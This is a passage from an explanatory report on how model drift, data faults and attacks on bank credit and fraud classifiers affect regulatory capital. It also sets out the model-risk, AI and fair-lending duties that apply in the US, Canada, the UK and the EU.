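The standardised figures also limit how much a faulty internal model can reduce capital. Once the Basel output floor is fully phased in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the standardised amount. The floor applies to the whole bank, but for this portfolio alone it would be 43.5 million euros. When the credit bureau's feed reports zero missed payments for half of group B, the IRB requirement falls from 44.6 million to 42.6 million, and the floor would reverse about half of that fall. It would have no effect in the concept drift case, because the reported 44.6 million is already above it.

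The United States is planning to remove internal models from credit-risk capital requirements. Its largest banks currently calculate their requirements both with and without internal models, and must meet the stricter result. In March 2026, the three federal banking agencies proposed a single framework instead. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) states that this would eliminate the "advanced approaches", which use banks' own estimates. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) puts the threshold for the largest banks at 700 billion dollars in assets.

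Schroeder (2026, *Bowman*) reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote on the proposal by the end of the year.

If the rules pass as proposed, drift in an American bank's PD model will affect its capital mainly through credit losses and CECL provisions. The bank's own PDs would not change its capital requirement, but borrowers' behaviour still could, because the OCC lists repayment history among the factors that would determine retail risk weights.

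### Fraud and attack losses

A successful attack on a classifier can cause a credit loss or an operational loss. Operational losses come from failed processes, people and systems and from outside events, including fraud. A bank normally records losses from stolen cards as operational. But when borrowers lie about their income and then default, the Basel rules exclude the loss from the bank's operational loss data if its credit-risk calculation already includes it. A report on operational losses may therefore omit much of the damage from attacks on a credit model.

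The attack can also lower the bank's reported capital requirement. When 5,000 group B borrowers misreport their details, the example portfolio's IRB requirement drops from 44.6 million to 43.6 million euros, although the risk hasn't changed. If the bank then recalibrates the borrowers recorded as group A to their observed default rate of 1.29%, the requirement rises to 47.3 million. This is higher than before the attack because the model now separates safe borrowers from risky ones less well.

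For operational losses, the Basel standard calculates capital in two steps. The business indicator component (BIC) depends on the size of the bank's income and activities. The internal loss multiplier (ILM) then adjusts it for past losses:

operational-risk capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. Suppose a bank has a business indicator component (BIC) of 195 million euros and average annual losses of 13 million. LC is also 195 million, so the internal loss multiplier is 1. If an attack on the bank's payment classifier then costs 20 million, the ten-year average rises by 2 million and the multiplier rises to 1.044. The bank needs another 8.5 million euros of capital for as long as the loss stays in the ten-year window.

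National authorities may fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU and the UK have done, so that past losses do not affect the requirement. There, the same attack reduces the bank's profit by 20 million euros but does not raise its operational-risk requirement. The American proposal would also base the requirement on business volume. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* describes this as a three-year average without internal models.

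Ignoring past losses makes requirements more stable and easier to compare, but it also means a bank can't lower this requirement by improving its fraud controls. The bank has to justify spending on those controls by the losses they prevent, or by a possible Pillar 2 add-on.

### Estimating attack losses from scenarios

Attack losses are hard to estimate from past frequencies, partly because attackers change their methods and partly because there may be no past cases. If a bank has had no organised attack on its credit model in ten years, that record is consistent with an annual probability anywhere from zero to about 26%, even assuming the probability never changed.

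The IRB formula also doesn't account for fraud rings, which can produce hundreds of related defaults in a healthy economy. It assumes that borrowers' individual misfortunes cancel out in a large portfolio, so that only an economic downturn causes many defaults at once.

A scenario starts from what an attacker could do. For example, suppose a group of brokers learns which answers lower the score:

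1. The brokers submit 30 false applications a day, each for a 10,000 euro loan.
2. The bank notices after 60 days, when many of the borrowers have missed their first payments.
3. By then it has made 1,800 loans worth 18 million euros.
4. It recovers 10%, so it loses 16.2 million.

That exceeds the portfolio's expected annual loss and is over a third of its required capital. Combined with the range of frequencies above, it gives an average annual loss of between zero and 4.2 million euros, a range too wide to be much use for setting capital.

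The scenario is more useful for choosing controls. The bank could cut the loss to 5.4 million euros by limiting these brokers to 10 loans a day, or by detecting the attack after 20 days instead of 60. It can test some of the assumptions by attacking its own model and timing its staff's response. Other assumptions, such as the number of brokers who might take part, remain guesses. The bank should therefore report several scenarios without giving any of them a precise probability.

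### Capital that follows monitoring results in market risk

In market risk, which covers losses from changes in prices, monitoring results already change capital by formula. A bank with an approved model estimates each day the loss it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. It then counts the exceptions, meaning the days with larger losses, over about 250 trading days. Under the current Basel standard, this count sets a multiplier on the capital calculated by the model:

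| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00 |

If exceptions are independent, an accurate model, with a true exception rate of 1%, has an 11% chance of producing five or more in a year. A model with a true rate of 3% has an 87% chance. The test therefore detects a fault this serious fairly reliably within a year, but it also flags some accurate models.

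The profit-and-loss attribution test compares the daily profits and losses implied by the risk model with those from the bank's full pricing systems, separately for each trading desk. It measures how closely they match using a rank correlation and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic described earlier. A desk passes with a correlation of at least 0.80 and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of at most 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the statistic is above 0.12, the bank must use the standardised approach for that desk. Results in between lead to a surcharge of at most half the difference between the standardised and model-based requirements. The American proposal also moves to desk-by-desk approval, according to Simpson Thacher.

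Supervisors could design a similar rule for credit classifiers, but the outcomes arrive more slowly and are less informative. A trading desk produces 250 daily results a year, while the thousands of outcomes from a loan portfolio all depend on the same economy, so in some ways they amount to a single observation.

The IRB formula can show how weak such a test would be. Replacing G(0.999) with G(0.95) gives 10.9%, the default rate that group B should exceed in only one year out of twenty if its PD is 6%. If the true PD nearly doubled to 11%, the default rate would exceed this limit in only about 46% of years, so a rule based on one year of defaults would miss the change more often than not.

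This result depends on the correlation in the formula. The Basel Committee derived the retail correlations partly from banks' own capital figures, and they may be too high for a particular portfolio. If group B's default rate had a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points from year to year, as in the earlier binomial example, the limit would be about 8.5% and the test would be much stronger. A multiplier would also raise capital requirements during recessions, when accurate long-run PDs look too low and banks can least afford it.

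The idea works better for card fraud, where outcomes are known within weeks and depend less on the economy. But fraud losses count as operational risk, for which capital often depends only on business volume, so the classifiers that supervisors could test most quickly have the weakest connection to capital.

For credit models, a more realistic rule would have repeated calibration failures trigger a supervisory review instead of an automatic charge. Some of the information needed is already public, because banks report their average PDs alongside the number of borrowers who defaulted in a Pillar 3 template explained by the Basel Committee (2021).

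### Should banks hold separate capital for model risk?

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, lists capital reserves as an example of how to manage residual model risk, the risk that remains after validation, monitoring and other controls. It lists them alongside more conservative models and contingency planning, and gives no formula for their size. Because reserves are only an example, a Canadian bank doesn't have to hold one for every model. The guideline takes effect in May 2027.

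One argument for a separate reserve is that existing requirements leave gaps. A classifier that sets prices or blocks payments can lose money without affecting any IRB estimate. Models that share a data supplier may also fail together, and margins set separately for each model may not reflect this. A bank could also charge the reserve to the business that uses the model, which would give its managers a reason to pay for repairs.

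Critics can reply that banks would be holding capital against the same risk twice. The Basel Committee chose the 99.9% level in the IRB formula partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates and other model uncertainty. The margin of conservatism also covers estimation error, and a Pillar 2 add-on may cover known faults. This objection is strong for IRB models, although the 99.9% level provides the same protection however well a model is maintained. It is much weaker for fraud and pricing models.

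Calculating the reserve is a bigger difficulty, because the bank would need another model and would have few past losses to check it against. In the example portfolio, undetected concept drift leaves the bank 6.8 million euros short and label shift leaves it 11.3 million short, but the bank can't tell from the data how likely either is. If it chose the larger figure, its reserve would equal a quarter of its IRB capital.

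Capital also doesn't improve any decisions. With a reserve of 11.3 million euros, the bank could absorb the loss from label shift, but it would still be approving unprofitable loans. Managers might postpone repairs because the reserve seemed to solve the problem.

A permanent charge on every model therefore looks hard to justify, but a temporary reserve for a specific uncertainty is more reasonable. For example, a bank could hold a reserve for a new sales channel until its first year of loans has matured, and base the amount on a stated scenario. Once the outcomes are known, the bank can release the reserve or replace it with a corrected PD and a higher provision.

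## What supervisors and the law require

A bank that corrects its provisions and capital after a model drifts may also have to validate the model again, ask a supervisor to approve a change, report an incident or compensate customers. These duties depend on the country, the size of the bank and what the model does. Some come from binding law, but many come from supervisory guidance, which describes the practices that examiners look for. Most of the regimes below deal with drift in some form, but only the EU's AI Act explicitly covers adversarial examples.

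### The American guidance of April 2026

American supervisors assessed model risk against a letter known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. According to that bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, so a scorecard now comes under the same general principles as any other model.

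The guidance is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk, according to *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) from the third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A bank that held only the 1 billion euro example portfolio would be far below the threshold, but an examiner could still treat the guidance as relevant if the bank relied on complex models for all its lending.

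The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. This covers the example classifier but not a fixed rule that declines anyone who missed a payment in the past year, even if the rule declines more applicants. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, though banks still have to decide which controls these systems need.

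The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that reason alone. (Only the FDIC's version includes the word "alone".) But all three agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner couldn't object just because a bank has no PSI report, but might object if the bank kept making unprofitable loans because nobody had checked the model.

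The grounds for such an objection are now narrower. The *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) from Ncontracts, a compliance vendor, reports that the OCC and FDIC narrowed their standards in a new rule on "unsafe or unsound practices". Their October 2025 proposal limited the term to imprudent practices that had materially harmed a bank's finances, were likely to do so, or created a material risk of loss for the deposit insurance fund. Undetected concept drift leaves the example portfolio 6.8 million euros short of provisions and capital, which might not count as material at a bank with 30 billion in assets.

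According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October 2026 to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

Under the April guidance, monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected after changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions. Such changes can cause both covariate shift and concept drift. If performance falls short, the bank may need to apply an overlay, adjust the model or redevelop it, depending on its own policy on deterioration.

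The agencies leave the choice of measures and limits to the bank. A bank that monitors only the PSI and a bank that tests calibration in every segment could both claim to follow the guidance, although the first would miss the concept drift in the example. Banks should also monitor models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

The guidance's sections on validation, monitoring and governance never use the word "drift" or mention adversarial inputs. The advice most relevant to attacks is to assess a model's limitations during development and over time. A bank could count an applicant's ability to overstate income as one of these limitations and test for it, but it could also follow the guidance closely without testing its model against attacks.

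### What American examiners may ask about AI

The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that AI was part of every bank examination but that regulators were not yet prescriptive about it. In April the agencies had said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance does not cover.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers systems with ordinary abilities. It applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, while the principles of Bulletin 2026-13 continue to apply to conventional credit and fraud classifiers.

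The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it mostly changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk.

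Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's suggestions on monitoring and security. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. This is close to the earlier distinction between average and worst-case loss, although a rare failure need not involve an attacker. A bank may also treat an agent's permissions and access to other software as part of the attack surface, meaning the points through which someone could attack the system.

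Suppose the bank uses an AI agent to read applicants' payslips and pass their incomes to the classifier. The April guidance applies to the classifier and the November framework to the agent. An attacker who can make the agent misread a payslip doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, so testing the two separately could miss the easiest attack. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks but gives them an idea of what examiners may consider.

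On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The framework therefore covers some lenders that no federal banking agency supervises. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that it contains questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Unlike the federal guidance of April, the framework also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). A lender below the $30 billion limit may get more detailed questions about AI from its state examiner than the federal guidance would lead it to expect.

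### Canada

Guideline E-23, from Canada's financial supervisor OSFI, is more explicit about drift. From 1 May 2027 it will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, trust companies and the branches of foreign banks. Small institutions are not exempt, but OSFI expects the effort to be proportionate to an institution's size and complexity and to the risk of each model. OSFI assesses institutions against the guideline, although it isn't a statute.

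The Canadian definition of a model is also broader than the American one, because it includes methods based on judgement. If a credit department scores small businesses using weights that experienced lenders chose, rather than weights estimated from data, the scorecard is still a model in Canada. But a model that carries no real risk may be exempt from most of the requirements.

For monitoring, an institution should set the frequency, scope and criteria according to a model's risk rating. It should track changes in five areas:

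- the model's performance
- how staff use the model
- the input data
- outside dependencies, such as a new version of a supplier's software
- the characteristics of whatever is being modelled, such as a product with new features.

It should also set breach thresholds and prepare contingency plans in case the model deteriorates or fails. OSFI singles out machine learning models for their "elevated potential for model drift" and their ability to change their own parameters.

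Drift that breaches a threshold should lead to a model review, which has to be independent of the developers. So should a significant change in the data, and OSFI gives altered definitions as an example. The data supplier's switch from income before tax to income after tax in the earlier example would have been enough to call for a review, before anyone calculated a PSI. After a review, the institution may keep using a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, but repeated breaches are a reason to retire it. OSFI also recommends keeping a retired model for some time as a benchmark or fallback.

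The guideline offers much less on attacks. Before deployment, an institution should assess related risks such as cybersecurity and infrastructure weaknesses. A security team could do this thoroughly and still miss the adversarial vulnerability in a credit model, because an applicant can exploit it by overstating income, without breaching any system. The institution would need to add a test for this itself.

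### United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles for model risk management in its supervisory statement SS1/23. The principles took effect on 17 May 2024 and apply to banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only those with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. They also cover these firms' other models, including those for pricing and fraud.

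Two British lenders might use the same classifier to approve the same kind of loan, but if only one has permission to use internal models, the statement does not apply to the other. The second lender must still manage its risks properly under the PRA's general rules.

A supervisory statement sets expectations and isn't a rule. However, the PRA expects each firm to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management, and British law lets regulators hold senior managers personally accountable for their areas. The American guidance also recommends clear responsibilities but attaches no comparable personal liability to them.

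The PRA expects firms to monitor model performance against their own thresholds and to revalidate models periodically. Its fifth principle covers how firms handle models with known problems, including overlays and limits on use. The PRA also wants firms to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that don't qualify as models. The fixed rule about missed payments, which the American guidance excludes, might therefore need monitoring in Britain.

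SS1/23 does not separately require adversarial testing. British banks deal with attacks mainly through their fraud controls and the rules on operational resilience, which cover a bank's ability to keep important services running during a disruption.

### Internal models in the euro area

Euro area banks that use the IRB approach have binding duties under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. A bank must regularly compare each grade's actual default rate with its estimated PD and analyse the reasons if the actual rate is outside the expected range. It must also have standards for deciding when a deviation is large enough to cast doubt on the estimate. If actual rates stay higher than expected, the bank must raise the estimate.

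Suppose group B is one of the bank's grades, with a PD of 6%, and 11% of its borrowers default in a year. The bank has to investigate, but the regulation lets the bank's standards take account of the business cycle, so one bad year doesn't automatically require a new PD. If the default rate stays near 11%, the bank has to raise its estimate. The regulation doesn't similarly require banks to lower estimates that are persistently too high, which is consistent with the margin of conservatism.

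The regulation requires a bank to get its supervisor's approval before recalibrating an IRB model if the change is material, and to notify the supervisor of other changes. Under criteria the EU adopted in 2014, one sign of a material change is a fall of at least 15% in the risk-weighted assets that the rating system covers. For the example portfolio, a 15% fall would reduce required capital from 44.6 million to about 37.9 million euros. Recalibrating after the concept drift raises the requirement to 46.4 million, so it would not be material by this test, but it could be for another reason, such as a substantial change in method.

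These rules make fully automatic retraining difficult for an IRB model. A system that refits itself every month might make a material change before the bank has asked for permission. The bank could instead have the system calculate new parameters every month, but adopt them only after checking whether they need approval.

The ECB's guide to internal models isn't law, but it sets out how the ECB interprets the rules. The July 2025 edition added a section on machine learning, under which banks should be able to explain these models adequately and a model's performance should justify its complexity. Drift can remove that justification when a complex model outperforms a simple scorecard by a wide margin at launch but not on later loans. A bank can check for this by running a simple model alongside the complex one.

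Neither the guide nor the regulation is mainly about attackers, but the regulation requires a bank to vet the data that go into a statistical rating model for accuracy, completeness and appropriateness. This is a legal reason to verify applicants' incomes. The requirement exists to protect the capital estimate, though, and doesn't call for a simulated attack.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to more lenders than the capital rules do, because it regulates uses of AI rather than types of institution. It classifies systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness, establish their credit scores, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the credit scoring category. The Act covers only AI systems, and lawyers disagree about whether a very simple statistical scorecard is one.

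High-risk systems were due to meet the Act's requirements from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that only recalibrates an old scorecard may therefore be exempt, but one that replaces it with a new type of model would probably have to comply. Fines for violations can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

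Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a classifier for its own use is a provider, while one that buys a classifier is usually a deployer and has fewer duties.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifetime, so a good result at launch isn't enough. The Act sets no minimum AUC, but the provider must include the system's accuracy and the method used to measure it in the instructions for use.

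The article also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after deployment to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such feedback occurs when a lender's interest rates cause some of the defaults it then trains on, as in the earlier example, or when a lender learns only from the applicants its own model approved.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, including, where appropriate, through measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't define a threat model or a passing score, so a provider could report excellent results after testing against only a weak attack. Until technical standards settle these questions, the bank should record the threat model and the attack it used in testing.

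Because of the fraud exemption, card-fraud classifiers are not high-risk and Article 15 doesn't apply to them, even though people try to fool them every day. It does apply to credit models, which applicants attack less openly. Banks have strong financial reasons to protect their fraud models anyway, and EU rules on digital security still apply to the systems that run them. A model that scores both fraud and creditworthiness would be harder to classify, but a bank would be unwise to rely on the exemption if the model's output helps decide who gets a loan.

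Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after selling them or putting them into service. A provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and use the results to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Banks may build this into the monitoring they already do under financial regulation. A vendor depends on its customers for outcome data, so a bank that buys a credit model should agree in the contract which default data it will share and how quickly.

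### Fair lending when the population shifts

A model that treats two communities alike at launch can later approve them at very different rates, even if nobody changes it. Correcting a drifted model can also widen the gap in approval rates. Suppose 20% of the applicants in the example belong to an ethnic minority. Group B contains 40% of minority applicants and 15% of the others, so it still makes up 20% of all applicants. At first, the bank approves both groups.

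After the concept drift, group B defaults at 11%. Recalibrating the model raises group B's score above the 7.4% threshold, so the bank declines the whole group. The bank could instead add contract type to the model and decline only the 70% of group B with temporary contracts, who default at 14%. The other 30% default at 4% and remain profitable. The table assumes that temporary contracts are equally common among group B applicants in both communities.

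| | Minority applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Recalibrated model | 60% | 85% | 0.71 |
| Recalibrated model with contract type | 72% | 89.5% | 0.80 |

American analysts often use a ratio of 0.80 as a warning level, a convention borrowed from employment law. The recalibrated model is well below it, although its probabilities are correct for groups A and B. Adding contract type brings the ratio just above 0.80 and lets the bank make more profitable loans. A later covariate shift could reopen the gap. If the share of minority applicants in group B rose from 40% to 50%, the first recalibrated model would approve 50% of minority applicants, and its ratio would fall to 0.59.

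American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, and disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than others. Under the usual test for disparate impact, a lender can defend a policy that serves a legitimate business need, but may still lose if a less discriminatory policy would meet the same need. In the example, the model with contract type is such an alternative.

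Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for it, and by September 2026 the CFPB, HUD and the FTC had also moved away from it, according to Ncontracts. Illinois wrote it into state law in the same period. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims, and an agency can't overturn that ruling. Disparate treatment remains illegal under federal law.

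Existing settlements can also outlast a change in policy. Ncontracts reports that a federal judge refused to let a bank end early a settlement over redlining, the practice of avoiding lending in minority neighbourhoods.

A lender that operates in several states therefore still has good reason to check approval rates by group whenever it recalibrates or retrains a model. For most loans other than mortgages, American lenders may not ask applicants for their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates can also drift as neighbourhoods change. Indirect discrimination, the corresponding concept in the EU and the UK, remains part of the law there.

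### From a finding to a duty

**Revalidation** depends mostly on the bank's own policy. Only Canada's guideline specifically lists drift and changed data definitions as reasons for a review. In all these regimes, a bank that ignores its own thresholds will struggle to persuade a supervisor that it manages model risk well.

**Model-change approval** applies mainly to IRB models. A bank usually doesn't need a supervisor's permission to change a fraud classifier or a model that only sets prices. Repairing a data feed restores the inputs the supervisor already approved, so it shouldn't need permission either. But if a bank finds that it no longer meets the IRB requirements, EU law requires it to notify the supervisor and either present a plan for returning to compliance or show that the effect is immaterial.

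**Incident reporting duties** depend on what happened as well as how much it cost. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU banks must report major technology incidents and send the first notice no later than 24 hours after discovery. American banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator once they determine that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their business, or is likely to. False loan applications may not qualify under either rule, because the applicants use the bank's systems as intended. In the earlier scenario, where brokers cost a bank 16.2 million euros, an American bank would instead have to file suspicious activity reports, generally within 30 days of detecting the suspected fraud.

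From December 2027, the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk credit models to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Concept drift might have to be reported if it led to unlawful discrimination, but not if it only cost the bank money.

**Customer redress** is most likely after a data fault. When the supplier switched to after-tax income, the model placed 20,000 group A borrowers in group B. If group A normally pays 100 euros less interest, the bank overcharged these customers by 2 million euros in total. Repairing the feed doesn't refund them. Under the Consumer Duty, British firms that cause their retail customers foreseeable harm must consider whether to compensate them.

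Declined applicants are harder to compensate because nobody knows what they would have gained from the loan. US lenders must give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal. If a broken data feed caused the refusal, the stated reason was probably false, and the bank should correct it and reconsider the application. In the EU, the new consumer credit directive gives applicants the right to have a person review an automated credit assessment, and member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. A bank that knows about a fault should review the affected refusals without waiting for each applicant to ask.

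The table shows where each finding is most likely to lead. The details depend on the country and on what the bank uses the model for.

| Finding | Revalidation | Model-change approval | Incident report | Customer redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | If the shift breaches a threshold or takes the model outside its intended use | If the bank materially extends an IRB model to new kinds of loan | Normally none | Rarely, if the predictions are still right |
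| Concept drift | Yes, once performance breaches a threshold | For a material change to an IRB model | Under the AI Act, if decisions breach fundamental rights | If wrong scores led to unfair prices or unaffordable loans |
| Data fault | Yes, if the fault or a new data definition is significant | Normally none for repairing the feed | If a major technology failure caused the fault | Likely for customers whom the bank overcharged or wrongly declined |
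| Exploited weakness | Yes, including a new attack on the repaired model | If the repair materially changes an IRB model | Suspicious activity report in the US; a security report if the attacker compromised the bank's systems | For victims of identity theft and honest customers whom the bank wrongly blocked |
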